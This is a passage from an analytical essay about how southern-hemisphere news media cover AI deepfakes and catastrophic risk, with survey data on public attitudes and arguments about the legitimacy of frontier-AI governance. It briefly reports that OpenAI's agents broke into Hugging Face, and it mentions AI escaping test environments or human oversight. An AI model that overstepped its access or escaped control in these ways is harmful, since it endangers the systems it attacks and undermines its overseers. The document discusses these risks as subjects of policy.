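A count also gives every fake the same weight. The Macri video in Buenos Aires counts the same as a meme, although it appeared when his party had only hours to respond. A sexual deepfake of a woman running for a town council might drive her out of politics without attracting enough attention to enter any database. The Brazilian organisation Coding Rights lists fake nudes among the types of synthetic image that circulate most in elections. Only four of the 25 people Veja names as the most frequent subjects of AI content in the first round are women, but such a ranking would not reveal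 abuse of lesser-known candidates.

The existence of deepfakes can also do harm by making it easier for politicians to dismiss real recordings as fake. After Nigeria's 2023 election, a news site published a phone call in which the candidate Peter Obi seemed to ask a bishop for help in a "religious war". His party called the recording a deepfake, but the site stood by it. Whoever was right, the existence of convincing fakes made the denial easier to believe. A study of how many deepfakes circulated would count at most one here.

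These objections show that low counts understate the problem, but not by how much. Garimella did examine private messages, and he found very little AI-generated content in them in 2023. Repeating his study during an election in a Brazilian city or an Indian state would do more to establish the size of the problem than another count of public posts.

### Why deepfakes make the news

Election deepfakes can get more coverage than their circulation would suggest because they suit ordinary news reporting. A deepfake has a date, a named victim and usually a local angle. A fact-checker can explain on the record what is wrong with it, and the clip itself illustrates the story well. In Brazil, reporters also had another story to write with each complaint to the electoral court and each ruling. A reporter writing about humans losing control of AI often has none of this material, and may have to begin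 with a scientist's opinion about something that has not happened.

News organisations also have a stake in the subject, because they defend their own profession when they expose deepfakes of journalists. Videos of journalists announcing invented news were among the most common deepfakes in Brazil. Lupa found César Tralli and Renata Vasconcellos, presenters at the broadcaster Globo, in dozens of AI posts. Fact-checkers depend on public concern about false information, although that does not make their counts wrong.

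Headlines about Lupa's findings often went further than the figures supported. Último Segundo wrote that deepfakes were taking over social networks, and Veja and The Rio Times both wrote of a flood. None of the three articles had a total number of political posts to compare with the AI posts. Some reports also understated the problem. Veja reported that 60% of the AI posts carried a label, when the figure was about 40%, and Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026) described a rise from 39 cases to 159, about four times as many.

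These stories came from domestic sources. Último Segundo's article was copy from Agência Brasil, the country's public news agency, about a Brazilian fact-checker's research on Brazilian politicians. Researchers who found that most of Brazil's AI warnings appeared in agency copy would therefore need to check which agency supplied it, because some of it would be as local as a staff reporter's work.

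Rare events can deserve heavy coverage. Newspapers report nearly every plane crash, and one convincing video on the night before a close vote could matter more than a thousand memes. But the number of articles about deepfakes doesn't show how many deepfakes there are. Brazil's federal prosecution service, the MPF, cites a widely repeated finding that generative AI was used in about 80% of the countries with competitive elections in 2024. That figure doesn't show how often AI was used either, because a country with one case counts the same as a country with a thousand.

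### Preparation for other AI risks, or a substitute

Deepfake stories could prepare readers for warnings about more dangerous AI. Readers learn from them that AI can do things its makers did not intend, and that harm may occur before a court can act. Brazil's rules also get readers used to the idea that a government may ban some uses of AI in advance, place duties on the companies that provide it and require whoever used it to prove there was no wrongdoing. Someone who accepts such rules for campaign videos is closer to accepting safety tests for frontier AI.

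The usual deepfake story blames a person, often a political opponent, and offers fact-checking, labels and fines as the remedy. A reader could follow every deepfake case in Brazil and conclude that AI is dangerous only when dishonest people use it. That conclusion leaves out the risk of people losing control of AI systems, which involves no such culprit and which labels would not help prevent.

The stronger claim, that deepfakes crowd out coverage of catastrophic risk, holds only if the two compete for the same space, and they may seldom do so. Political reporters cover what a campaign posted about Lula, while a story about an AI agent that escapes its test environment is more likely to go to the technology or world pages. Specialist AI reporters would have to choose between the subjects, but many newsrooms have none. Researchers could check by counting articles about catastrophic risk in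 the months before and after an election. If the count fell more during the campaign than the count of other technology stories, that would be evidence of crowding out.

Repeated alarm could also make readers sceptical. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that people warned of an AI misinformation crisis when new language models came out in both 2019 and 2023, and the Columbia Journalism Review's *Mindless Reply* (2024) accused the American press of panicking about election deepfakes. Voters who expect a catastrophe and then see mostly memes may discount the next warning about AI, even one from different people about a different danger.

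## Surveys of what the public thinks about AI risk

Researchers have to survey newspaper readers to learn whether they look forward to AI or fear it, because the coverage can't show this. The answers depend heavily on the question. A call-centre worker in Nairobi might enjoy using a chatbot, doubt its accuracy, expect to lose her job to it and never have wondered whether humans could lose control of such systems. One survey could count her as excited about AI, another as distrustful and a third as worried, all without measuring her views on catastrophic risk.

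### What people told interviewers in person

The most reliable country figures come from Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the results of its survey of 25 countries. Between January and April 2025, interviewers questioned nationally representative samples of adults in India, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Argentina, Brazil and Mexico. They did so face to face to reach people who are not online. They described AI as technology that learns human tasks such as recognising speech, and asked how much people had heard or read about it. They then asked whether its increased use in daily life made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

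The table gives percentages of adults from Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025). Pew surveyed Americans online or by telephone and Britons by telephone.

| | Heard nothing about AI | More excited | More concerned | Equally both | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 35 | 16 | 19 | 39 | 26 |
| Kenya | 49 | 17 | 31 | 43 | 10 |
| Nigeria | 32 | 20 | 24 | 36 | 20 |
| South Africa | 34 | 18 | 30 | 42 | 10 |
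| Argentina | 28 | 13 | 39 | 41 | 6 |
| Brazil | 30 | 10 | 48 | 37 | 5 |
| Mexico | 27 | 13 | 35 | 47 | 6 |
| UK | 10 | 13 | 39 | 46 | 2 |
| US | 5 | 10 | 50 | 38 | 1 |

In all seven southern countries, more people were mainly concerned about AI than mainly excited, though the difference was small in India and Nigeria. Brazilians were about as concerned as Americans, and Argentines were exactly as concerned as Britons. The figures aren't evidence that the Global South has a shared attitude to AI.

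In India, 19% of people were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 50% in the United States, but most of this difference comes from Indians who gave no answer. The share who were mainly excited was only six percentage points higher in India. Many of the Indians who gave no answer may have had no opinion, since 35% of Indians had heard nothing about AI and another 19% couldn't or wouldn't say whether they had.

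Pew's question was also only about AI in daily life, so someone who likes automatic translation but fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus could honestly answer "more excited".

### Indians on the internet

Online surveys make India look far more enthusiastic. The market research company Ipsos interviewed about 1,000 Indians for a 32-country survey in March and April 2026. According to its *71% Indians Say AI’s Societal Benefits Outweigh Environmental Costs* (2026), 79% said AI made them excited and 63% said it made them nervous. These figures add up to 142%, so at least 42% said both. Pew made people choose one answer, and 39% of Indians chose "equally both". The two surveys therefore conflict less than the 79% suggests.

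The Ipsos and Pew surveys also reached different people. Ipsos (2026) describes its Indian respondents as "affluent Indian online consumers", and 82% of them said they understood what AI was. In Pew's survey, only 46% of Indians had heard even a little about it. Readers of the Times of India or The Hindu probably have more in common with the Ipsos sample, so that sample may be better for comparing English-language newspapers with their audience, although it represents the whole country poorly.

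In the Ipsos survey, 65% of respondents expected AI to improve the national economy and 58% thought it could replace them in their jobs, so at least 23% believed both. Indian newspapers likewise present AI as promising for the country but threatening to individuals.

Urban Indians can seem unusually fearful of AI when surveys ask about danger, so a high score for excitement is not evidence that people feel safe. In a survey by the research company Forrester, reported in Outlook Business' *High Awareness, Higher Anxiety*, 45% of respondents in India's big cities considered AI a serious threat to society, compared with 36% in Australia and 28% in Singapore. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also records that nervousness about AI rose most sharply in India.

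The choice of sample can reverse the ranking of rich and poor countries. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a global study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, found that people in emerging economies reported more AI training and literacy than people in advanced ones. Pew, by contrast, found that people in richer countries had heard much more about AI. Awareness of AI is different from feeling competent to use it, but a likely reason for the conflict is that many surveys in poorer countries reach mainly educated people with good internet access.

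Ipsos' *Our Life With AI 2025 Survey* (2026), conducted for Google, covered about 1,000 adults in each of 21 countries, including India, Nigeria, South Africa, Brazil, Mexico and Argentina. Ipsos interviewed them in September and October 2025. It recruited some of them by river sampling, which means inviting people while they are browsing websites. This method misses everyone without internet access.

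### Trust in governments to regulate AI

Pew also asked how much people trusted their own country, the United States, China and the European Union (EU) "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". The table shows the percentage in each country who had a lot of trust or some trust.

| | Own country | US | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89 | 64 | 27 | 44 |
| Kenya | 54 | 62 | 61 | 58 |
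| Nigeria | 46 | 79 | 79 | 72 |
| South Africa | 64 | 50 | 57 | 42 |
| Argentina | 33 | 35 | 39 | 31 |
| Brazil | 36 | 35 | 32 | 26 |
| Mexico | 50 | 24 | 38 | 35 |

Nigerians trusted all three foreign powers to regulate AI far more than they trusted Nigeria, while no more than 39% of Argentines or 36% of Brazilians trusted any of the three or their own country. In India, 89% trusted their own country, the highest such share in the survey, but this can't be a considered verdict on Indian AI policy. Since 54% of Indians had either heard nothing about AI or did not say whether they had, at least 43% of the sample were in that group and still trusted India to regulate it.

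Poushter and colleagues found that people with a favorable opinion of the United States, China or the EU were more likely to trust it to regulate AI. The answers may therefore reflect these powers' reputations more than what people want done about AI. They also don't measure support for international rules. A Nigerian could trust American officials to regulate AI competently and still object to an American rule that applied in Nigeria.

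### Fear of losing control

Surveys of people in the Global South have covered everyday worries about AI for years. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) reports on a survey of 10,005 people in eight countries, including Brazil, India and Nigeria. Many worried about privacy and job losses. The most common view was that AI's overall effect could be good or bad, depending on what happened.

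Ipsos asked an early question about loss of control in its predictions survey for 2023, which the World Economic Forum (2023) reported that March. It asked 24,471 adults in 34 countries whether a rogue AI program was likely to cause problems around the world that year. An average of 27% thought so, and the share was significantly higher in India. The fear therefore existed in India before the best-known public warnings of spring 2023. However, respondents could have taken "problems" to mean anything from a long power cut to the end of civilisation.

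A more recent poll suggests that people also think of loss of control without much prompting. *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a survey by the research company Public First in at least 15 countries. A version dated 22 June 2026 lists Brazil, India, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa among them (GZERO Media, 2026). Loss of human control was one of the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse, and many respondents described AI that "takes control". These findings combine all the countries, so they do not show how common the fear was in Nigeria or Brazil.

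The media monitoring company Carma gave people in 19 countries a list of risks and asked which, if any, they saw as serious. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) reports that 45% chose job losses, 40% chose AI systems operating beyond meaningful human oversight, and 22% chose AI that makes it easier to create biological, chemical or other dangerous materials.

Some people who ticked "beyond meaningful human oversight" may never have thought about that risk before they saw it on the list. The phrase could also describe a welfare system that rejects claims without any official checking them. Carma's 6,300 respondents included 400 Indians and 300 people each from Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa, but no Kenyans, Nigerians or Chileans.

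None of these figures is about human extinction specifically. They also do not show whether people who fear losing control of AI are more willing than others to accept international rules. Finding that out would require asking the same people about both.

### Carma's comparison of news and audiences

Carma's 2025 study of news from 37 countries and territories is the most direct comparison of coverage with public opinion. Carma also surveyed people in 19 of them, according to *Hype, hope or harm?*, the request page for the full report. The coverage was mostly optimistic, and the public was more cautious. Marketing-Interactive's *Media optimism anchors global AI narrative despite gap in public trust* reports that the media emphasised loss of human control, while the public worried more about cybercrime and misinformation. This is not what the claim that the media neglect catastrophic risks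 would predict. Middle East AI News adds that loss of control became more prominent in the news during 2025.

Sanchis' follow-up covers 6,006 articles from January to June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It gives each risk's share of risk coverage and the percentage of survey respondents who chose that risk. The two figures are not directly comparable, because respondents could choose several risks and their percentages add up to 303%. Dividing each percentage by that total gives the risk's share of all choices, which can be compared with its share of coverage.

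| Risk | % of respondents who chose it | % of all choices | % of risk coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime and fraud | 51 | 17 | 18 |
| Misinformation and deepfakes | 46 | 15 | 19 |
| Job losses | 45 | 15 | 20 |
| Privacy and surveillance | 43 | 14 | 15 |
| AI beyond human oversight | 40 | 13 | 13 |
| Autonomous weapons | 36 | 12 | 8 |
| Biological, chemical and other dangerous materials | 22 | 7 | 1 |
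| Bias and discrimination | 20 | 7 | 5 |

AI beyond human oversight had the same share in the news as in the public's answers. Biological and chemical dangers were much more common in the answers than in the news. People who get no warning from a newspaper may still think of these dangers after seeing a film or reading Carma's list. The figures combine all the countries, so the gap could be larger or smaller in India or South Africa.

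Carma sells media analysis, and its report ends with advice for public relations staff. The report gives no details of how Carma recruited the respondents. Even a random sample of 300 people would have a margin of error of nearly six percentage points, so the national results are rough.

Two surveys gave very different results for Brazil in 2025. Carma's study placed it among the four countries where the public was most favourable to AI, according to Middle East AI News, while Pew's survey placed it among the five most concerned of 25 countries. Carma asked people in 2026, and probably also in 2025, which emotion they felt most strongly, a question that leaves little room for mixed feelings. Pew also interviewed Brazilians in person, including people with little education, who in most countries are more concerned than others. A researcher who used only Carma's figures could conclude that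 hopeful newspapers had made the Brazilian public hopeful, but Pew found that hardly any Brazilians were mainly excited.

### Whether coverage shapes opinion

People appear to worry more about AI in countries where newspapers report more harm from it. In Allaham and colleagues' data, which end in October 2024, the share of AI articles that reported a harm was 19% in Israel, 25% in India and about 43% in South Africa, Britain and the United States. In Pew's survey a few months later, the share of people who were mainly concerned about AI was 21% in Israel, 19% in India, 30% in South Africa, 39% in Britain and 50% in the United States. The correlation between the two sets is about 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match.

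But with only five countries, unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least this strong about 9% of the time. South Africa also fits poorly, because its outlets reported harm about as often as American ones did, yet a far smaller share of its people were mainly concerned. And the articles were all in English, which many of the Indians Pew interviewed cannot read.

Other differences between countries, such as wealth and age, could explain both the news and public opinion. Poushter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between a country's income per person and the share of people who had heard a lot about AI. In Israel, 46% of adults under 35 were mainly excited, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and over. If two countries had only these two age groups, with the same opinions as in Israel, and 70% of adults were young in one country but 30% in the other, then 37% of adults would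 be mainly excited in the first and 24% in the second, purely because of the difference in age.

The effect of people's experience with AI on their opinions is harder to separate from the effect of news coverage. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* ranks India and Nigeria highest for both trust in AI and its use at work. People may trust AI because it has helped them in their jobs, or they may use it because they already trusted it. Opinion can also influence coverage, since an editor whose readers are enthusiastic about AI has a reason to print hopeful stories about it.

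Changes over time also fit poorly with the idea that coverage strongly affects public opinion. Sanchis reports that between 2025 and the first half of 2026, the positive share of Carma's articles fell from 57% to 47%. Signals of trust in the coverage fell from 35% to 26%, while the share of the public who felt trust more strongly than any other emotion rose from 28% to 33%. Sanchis suggests that people were relying more on their own experience of AI. That is plausible, but Carma did not test it, and opinion may lag behind the news. The news sample also grew from 37 to 45 countries, which could account for some of the change in tone.

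An experiment could separate the effect of a news story from these other influences. Researchers could randomly assign adults in Lagos, Lucknow and São Paulo to read, or hear in their own language, one of two reports about the same new AI data centre. One would describe the jobs it brings, and the other the risk that its developers might lose control of the AI. A third group would get a story about something else. The researchers would then ask everyone how excited they are about AI, how much they trust it, and what they think about jobs, loss of control and international rules. They would ask again a month later to see whether any effect lasted. They should also record who had already heard of AI, because a single story may influence people much more if they are new to the subject.

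## What the coverage means for the legitimacy of frontier AI governance

A Kenyan who has never heard that AI might escape human control may one day live under international rules meant to prevent it. Some people would say these rules have no authority over her because nobody told her what they were for. Whether that is right depends on what makes an institution legitimate and on how much say countries like Kenya have had in AI governance so far.

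### What legitimacy requires

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes between an institution's normative legitimacy, which is its right to make rules, and its sociological legitimacy, which is the public's belief that it has that right. An agency could have one without the other, for example if it is corrupt but has good publicity, or if it is honest but nobody has heard of it.

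People have a reason to respect a normatively legitimate institution's rules even when they have not judged each rule to be good, just as club members have a reason to follow rules they agreed to when they joined. Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution can be legitimate and deserve support even if it is unfair in some respects, because people disagree about what justice requires and making the world fairer takes working institutions.

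The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguishes two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from participation, when a government responds to what its people say they want. Output legitimacy comes from results, when it solves problems they share. Rules against an AI catastrophe are hard to judge by results. If ten years pass without a disaster, a newspaper reader in Accra can't tell whether the rules prevented one or the danger was never great. Participation therefore matters more for these rules than for a vaccination campaign, where people can see a disease disappear.

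Buchanan and Keohane reject three simple tests of legitimacy. Requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. The continuing consent of democracies is normally necessary, they argue, but not enough. Weak states have little choice but to join bodies such as the World Trade Organization, and democratic governments tend to neglect the foreigners their decisions affect. Global democracy is not feasible because no worldwide public regularly discusses common problems.

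They propose several criteria instead. An institution should not persist in serious injustice, especially violations of basic human rights. It should provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and its conduct should roughly match its stated procedures and goals. Outsiders also need to be able to check all this. The information has to be easy to obtain, someone has to put it together and interpret it, and it has to reach people who can hold the institution to account and want to use it. A long report on a UN website meets the first of these conditions for anyone who reads English but possibly none of the others, which news media can help to meet.

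Buchanan and Keohane also allow that an institution can fail one or two of their criteria and still be legitimate if the alternative is bad enough. This exception is a little worrying for AI, because whoever predicts the worst catastrophe would have to meet the lowest standard. The public therefore needs some independent way to check the prediction.

### Who took part and with what power

International governance of frontier AI has so far consisted mostly of declarations, reports and talks.

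| Process | Participants from India, Africa and Latin America | Their power |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 | India, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil and Chile signed the declaration | To sign a non-binding text |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | None signed the leaders' declaration; India, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Chile and Mexico joined the ministers' statement | To sign a non-binding text |
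| Paris summit, February 2025 | India was co-chair; signatories included Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa, Brazil, Chile and Mexico | India helped set the agenda |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | India was host; 88 countries had endorsed the declaration within days | India led on the agenda |
| Network of AI safety institutes, November 2024 | Kenya was a founding member | To take part in joint technical work |
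| International AI Safety Report, 2025 edition | India, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil, Chile and Mexico nominated advisers | To comment on drafts |
| UN scientific panel, 2026 | Experts from every region | To assess evidence |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Open to all UN members | To discuss |
| US–China dialogue, agreed in September 2026 | None | None |

Southern participation in the summits grew greatly between Bletchley Park and New Delhi, while the summits' main subject shifted from catastrophic risk to development and the uses of AI. Southern governments therefore gained influence over the series as it moved away from the risk that prompted it. India, as host, presumably wanted the change.

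Signing a text also gives a country little power. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) records that more than 100 countries co-sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on AI that the United States proposed, but many of them may have had little to do with its wording.

The UN panel is the most representative of the scientific bodies. Its 40 members published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and their first full report is due in 2027. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory. Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that during the negotiations to set up the panel, the developing countries wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts and a loose link to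 the panel, so that they could advise on how it was run. Northern governments strongly opposed any channel for governments to influence it.

A link to governments would have given countries in the global South a voice, but it would also have let every government try to soften findings it disliked. Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel, whose assessments take six or seven years, which would be too slow to be useful for AI. Nearly all governments agreed that the AI panel should be independent of technology companies. Yet Oweke notes that four of the 40 experts have their main jobs at large American technology firms, which is relevant to whether the panel's conduct matches its stated goals.

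The United States and China have far more power. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to the UN panel's report as summarised in dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. The rest of the world, including Europe and Japan, has the remaining 10%.

In September 2026 the US and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for alerting each other to incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the talks would begin by November. The official American text calls them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese text calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). On 10 November the US Treasury secretary,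 Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that on the same day Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety. After the year's summits and talks, the two countries had a dialogue and an alert channel but had announced no rules for frontier AI.

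Brazil did become subject to a new rule that week, but Washington imposed it alone. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need an American licence to ship advanced AI chips to Brazil and four countries in South-East Asia, though companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt. The rule is meant to stop Chinese firms from using American chips through data centres abroad, so it addresses rivalry with China rather than catastrophic risk. Still, it may affect a Brazilian company that wants to build a data centre more than any declaration Brazil has signed.

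### The argument from coverage, step by step

People who think that thin news coverage undermines rules on frontier AI could set out their argument like this:

1. International rules need the informed consent of the people they bind or seriously affect, or must at least give those people a voice.
2. People can't have an informed view of a danger they have not heard of, and news media are one of the main ways they hear about distant dangers.
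3. In India, Africa and Latin America, catastrophic AI risk reaches readers as a foreign concern, if it reaches them at all.
4. Rules against catastrophic AI risk therefore lack legitimacy there.

The first premise treats the people bound by a rule and the people affected by it as one group. A rule that makes OpenAI test its models binds OpenAI, but it affects a shopkeeper in Lima only indirectly, perhaps because a product arrives later or works more safely. If everyone affected by a rule had to consent to it, nobody could regulate trade or aviation. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, an essay on the philosopher Tom Christiano, argues that the effects of decisions on people's interests do not justify global democracy, because countries are not yet interdependent enough.

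A catastrophe caused by AI may be an exception, because a loss of control that killed people everywhere would affect Peruvians as much as Americans, however little their countries trade. This is a reason to give Peru a say in rules meant to prevent human extinction, but not in every rule about chatbots.

AI companies also develop and release powerful models without consulting the public in Lima. If the public's ignorance makes safety rules less legitimate, it should reduce the legitimacy of the development that creates the danger by at least as much. The first premise therefore supports regulating frontier AI at least as strongly as it supports objecting to the regulations.

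The second premise is right that news matters, but it leaves open how many people need to be informed. Few people could explain how international nuclear inspections work, and most rely on officials, legislators and scientists to keep watch. Buchanan and Keohane's conditions concern those who can hold an institution to account, so a well-staffed parliamentary committee in Brasília might meet them without coverage from Folha de S.Paulo. But Buchanan and Keohane also warn that the public's influence can become nominal when the chain of delegation is long. A committee that no journalist follows has less reason to use what it knows, and it may not know much. *The Global South can't afford to sit out the AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Rwandan newspaper The New Times, argues that policymakers in many developing countries, like the public, have a shallow understanding of AI.

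The third premise has the least evidence behind it. Existential risk was rare in English-language news from every region up to October 2024, and nobody has counted who wrote the southern stories about it. Coverage of the UN panel's report in July 2026 gives a small example of a warning that was reported. *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*, published by Capital FM in Nairobi, quoted both of the panel's co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, who said science cannot guarantee AI "will not cause catastrophic harm", and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, who spoke of risks "to our species".

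Two state news agencies, China's Xinhua and the UAE's WAM, gave their subscribers less about catastrophe. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) kept Bengio's warning but replaced Ressa's mention of the species with an ellipsis. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) has neither quotation and mentions loss of control once, in a list of dangers. A newspaper that printed WAM's report would have given its readers a milder account than Capital FM did. News agencies can therefore filter out warnings of catastrophe as well as spread them.

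It is also debatable whether the warning in Capital FM was foreign in any sense that matters. A Canadian described the danger, but Capital FM's readers face it too. The same article quoted Amandeep Singh Gill, the Indian diplomat who is the UN's envoy for digital technologies, on workers whom AI could displace where institutions are weak. Readers got the warnings about catastrophe and about development together, from a body with members from every region.

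Even if the first three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because it depends on why a newspaper doesn't cover a risk. If an editor in Kampala has never heard of the risk of losing control of AI, her readers are uninformed. If she thinks other harms deserve the space, she could still strongly favour international rules against catastrophe. If her reporters could not get documents from the companies, her complaint is with the companies rather than the rules.

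States can also consent when their newspapers say little. The ministers' statement at Seoul, which India and five African and Latin American states joined, discussed severe risks such as AI that evades human oversight. Scharpf's (2007) account of the European Union (EU) in *Reflections on multilevel legitimacy* helps explain this kind of consent. National governments and courts apply nearly all EU law, so citizens comply because they accept their own state's authority. The EU's legitimacy matters mainly to the governments that carry out its decisions. Similarly, Indians would probably encounter an AI treaty as Indian law, and most Indians surveyed by Pew said they trusted India to regulate AI.

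This route works less well where people can't vote their government out or, like many Nigerians, don't trust it to regulate AI. Buchanan and Keohane would add that a government that systematically violates its citizens' rights has no legitimacy to pass on.

A weaker version of the argument survives these objections. For Scharpf, the point of legitimacy is to get people to comply voluntarily with decisions they don't like. International rules on frontier AI have so far required almost nothing that ordinary Ugandans or Chileans would dislike, so their legitimacy has hardly been tested. Suppose a future agreement restricted which AI models a hospital in Kampala could download. People who had read only about AI's promise for medicine would probably see the restriction as foreign and pointless, and a politician could easily turn them against it. Thin coverage could therefore make public support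 for the agreement fragile, though it would not make the agreement illegitimate in the normative sense.

### The case for putting present harms first

Some critics believe that talk of catastrophe distracts from harm that AI is already doing. Timnit Gebru, an Ethiopian-born computer scientist who works in the United States, made this case with three colleagues in March 2023, in reply to a call to pause AI training. They pointed to the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies.

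The argument is strongest where the state has the fewest specialists. A ministry with two people who understand AI can either send them to a summit on loss of control or have them check the program that decides who gets food aid. A family wrongly refused food needs help now, whereas loss of control may never happen. Tombe (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, describes the continent as more exposed to AI's harms, with limited infrastructure and influence, and argues that global governance alone will not be enough. If African officials have little influence abroad, they may do more good working on problems at home.

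African ministers have also put practical uses ahead of distant dangers. Tech Policy Press' *AGI vs. AAI* describes a summit where policymakers kept returning to "use cases" and announced a centre in Rwanda to help deploy AI in health care, farming and education. Nigeria's communications minister, Bosun Tijani, said there that "African countries need to have clarity on what they want to do with AI". A government that starts by asking what it wants to do with AI is unlikely to turn quickly to the risk of losing control of it, though Tijani was not attacking safety rules.

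The argument holds only if attention to one risk reduces attention to the other, and nobody has shown that this happens in news coverage or in ministries in the global South. Some measures also address both risks. An official trained to audit a welfare algorithm would be better prepared to read a safety report on a frontier model, and a duty to report incidents could cover both a wrongful arrest and an AI agent's attack on a bank.

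### The case for helping to set the rules

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case that southern countries have a large stake in preventing catastrophe. Cecil Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, an AI safety research programme in Nairobi, and the Canadian think tank CIGI published the paper. Abungu and colleagues use "highly capable AI" to mean systems that do economically valuable mental work at least as well as people, which they expected within five to ten years.

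The paper describes six dangers. AI could take away the advantage of cheap labour, make armed conflicts deadlier, strengthen authoritarian governments, manipulate people on a new scale and deepen the dominance of Western culture. It could also pursue goals its makers never intended and kill very many people, possibly everyone. Five of the six extend problems that southern newspapers already cover, so the choice between present harms and future catastrophe looks partly artificial.

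Abungu and colleagues then argue that national rules would come too late. People can get round a ban on an online AI system with a virtual private network. A government that tries to slow the system down may not know which data centres run it, and they may be abroad. As far as the team knew, no regulator in the Global South had yet investigated how anyone in its country was using AI. The team therefore argues that Southern governments should try to influence the companies and their home governments while development is still under way, through expert study groups, national policies on highly capable AI and coalitions of like-minded states.

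Events have made the warning about autonomy more convincing. The paper illustrated what AI agents could do in 2024 with one that ordered a pizza by telephone, and nineteen months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The section on manipulation is weaker. Abungu and colleagues argue that people in the Global South are vulnerable because they trust AI more and have had less schooling. But the surveys they cite as evidence of high trust include online polls, and Pew's face-to-face interviews found much less enthusiasm.

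Their plan also needs leverage, but they say little about what would make OpenAI or the US government listen to a coalition of African states. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) had already asked, in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, what countries outside the race could contribute. Countries with large markets, such as India, probably have the most leverage because AI companies want customers there, whereas Uganda has a much smaller market to withhold.

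The paper offers a good answer to the charge that fear of extinction comes from abroad. Many ethnic communities in the Global South value care for future generations, and extinction would prevent those generations from existing. A journalist could present the risk in those terms without quoting Californian sources.

### The case for a bargain

A third group of writers would make access to AI part of any agreement. Governments that accept limits on a technology usually want something in return. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, and recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI agreement could similarly offer computing power, training and money to governments that accept safety rules.

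In *The Global South Needs to Own Its AI Revolution*, Kallot (2025) writes from Nairobi that the Global North is on course to dominate AI and create new economic and cultural dependency. She wants investment in distributed computing and grassroots innovation. Okolo and Raji (2026) call for a redistribution of resources as well as meaningful participation. In *AI and the Global South* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, recommends rules that each country can adapt to its own needs.

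Buchanan and Keohane's theory contains an objection to this position. They criticise "duty dumping", the assumption that an institution has a duty merely because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. An agency that tests frontier models doesn't become illegitimate because it fails to build data centres in Ghana. But they also accept that people reasonably care how an institution distributes the burdens it creates. If a safety agreement slowed the arrival of useful AI in Ghana, help with computing power could be fair compensation for the delay rather than an unrelated demand.

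The bargain could also backfire. McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that the UN's plans for spreading AI depend on private investment and could leave southern countries more reliant on the northern companies whose power the panel criticises. A country given free access to an American model would gain its benefits but could not inspect it. Cheap access to a medical chatbot poses little risk to the rest of the world, but handing out copies of a model that could help someone design a virus would increase the danger the agreement is meant to reduce.

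### Seats, money, translation and reporting

The simplest remedy is to give southern countries more seats on AI governance bodies. Encode Justice (2025), a youth organisation that campaigns on AI, argues that including them makes agreements look fairer and leaves companies fewer places to escape regulation. Southern officials also know things that northern ones may not, such as how AI affects people who work without contracts. But a seat gives a country little influence if the body makes no decisions. Buchanan and Keohane also note that the World Bank was highly accountable, but mainly to its largest donors.

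The most useful seat for these countries would be at the US–China talks, but neither government has offered one. The two governments might agree to a more modest request, to pass on alerts from their incident channel to any country that an AI incident threatens. A warning about rogue AI agents would be more useful to a central bank in Nairobi than another declaration, and giving it would require little of either government.

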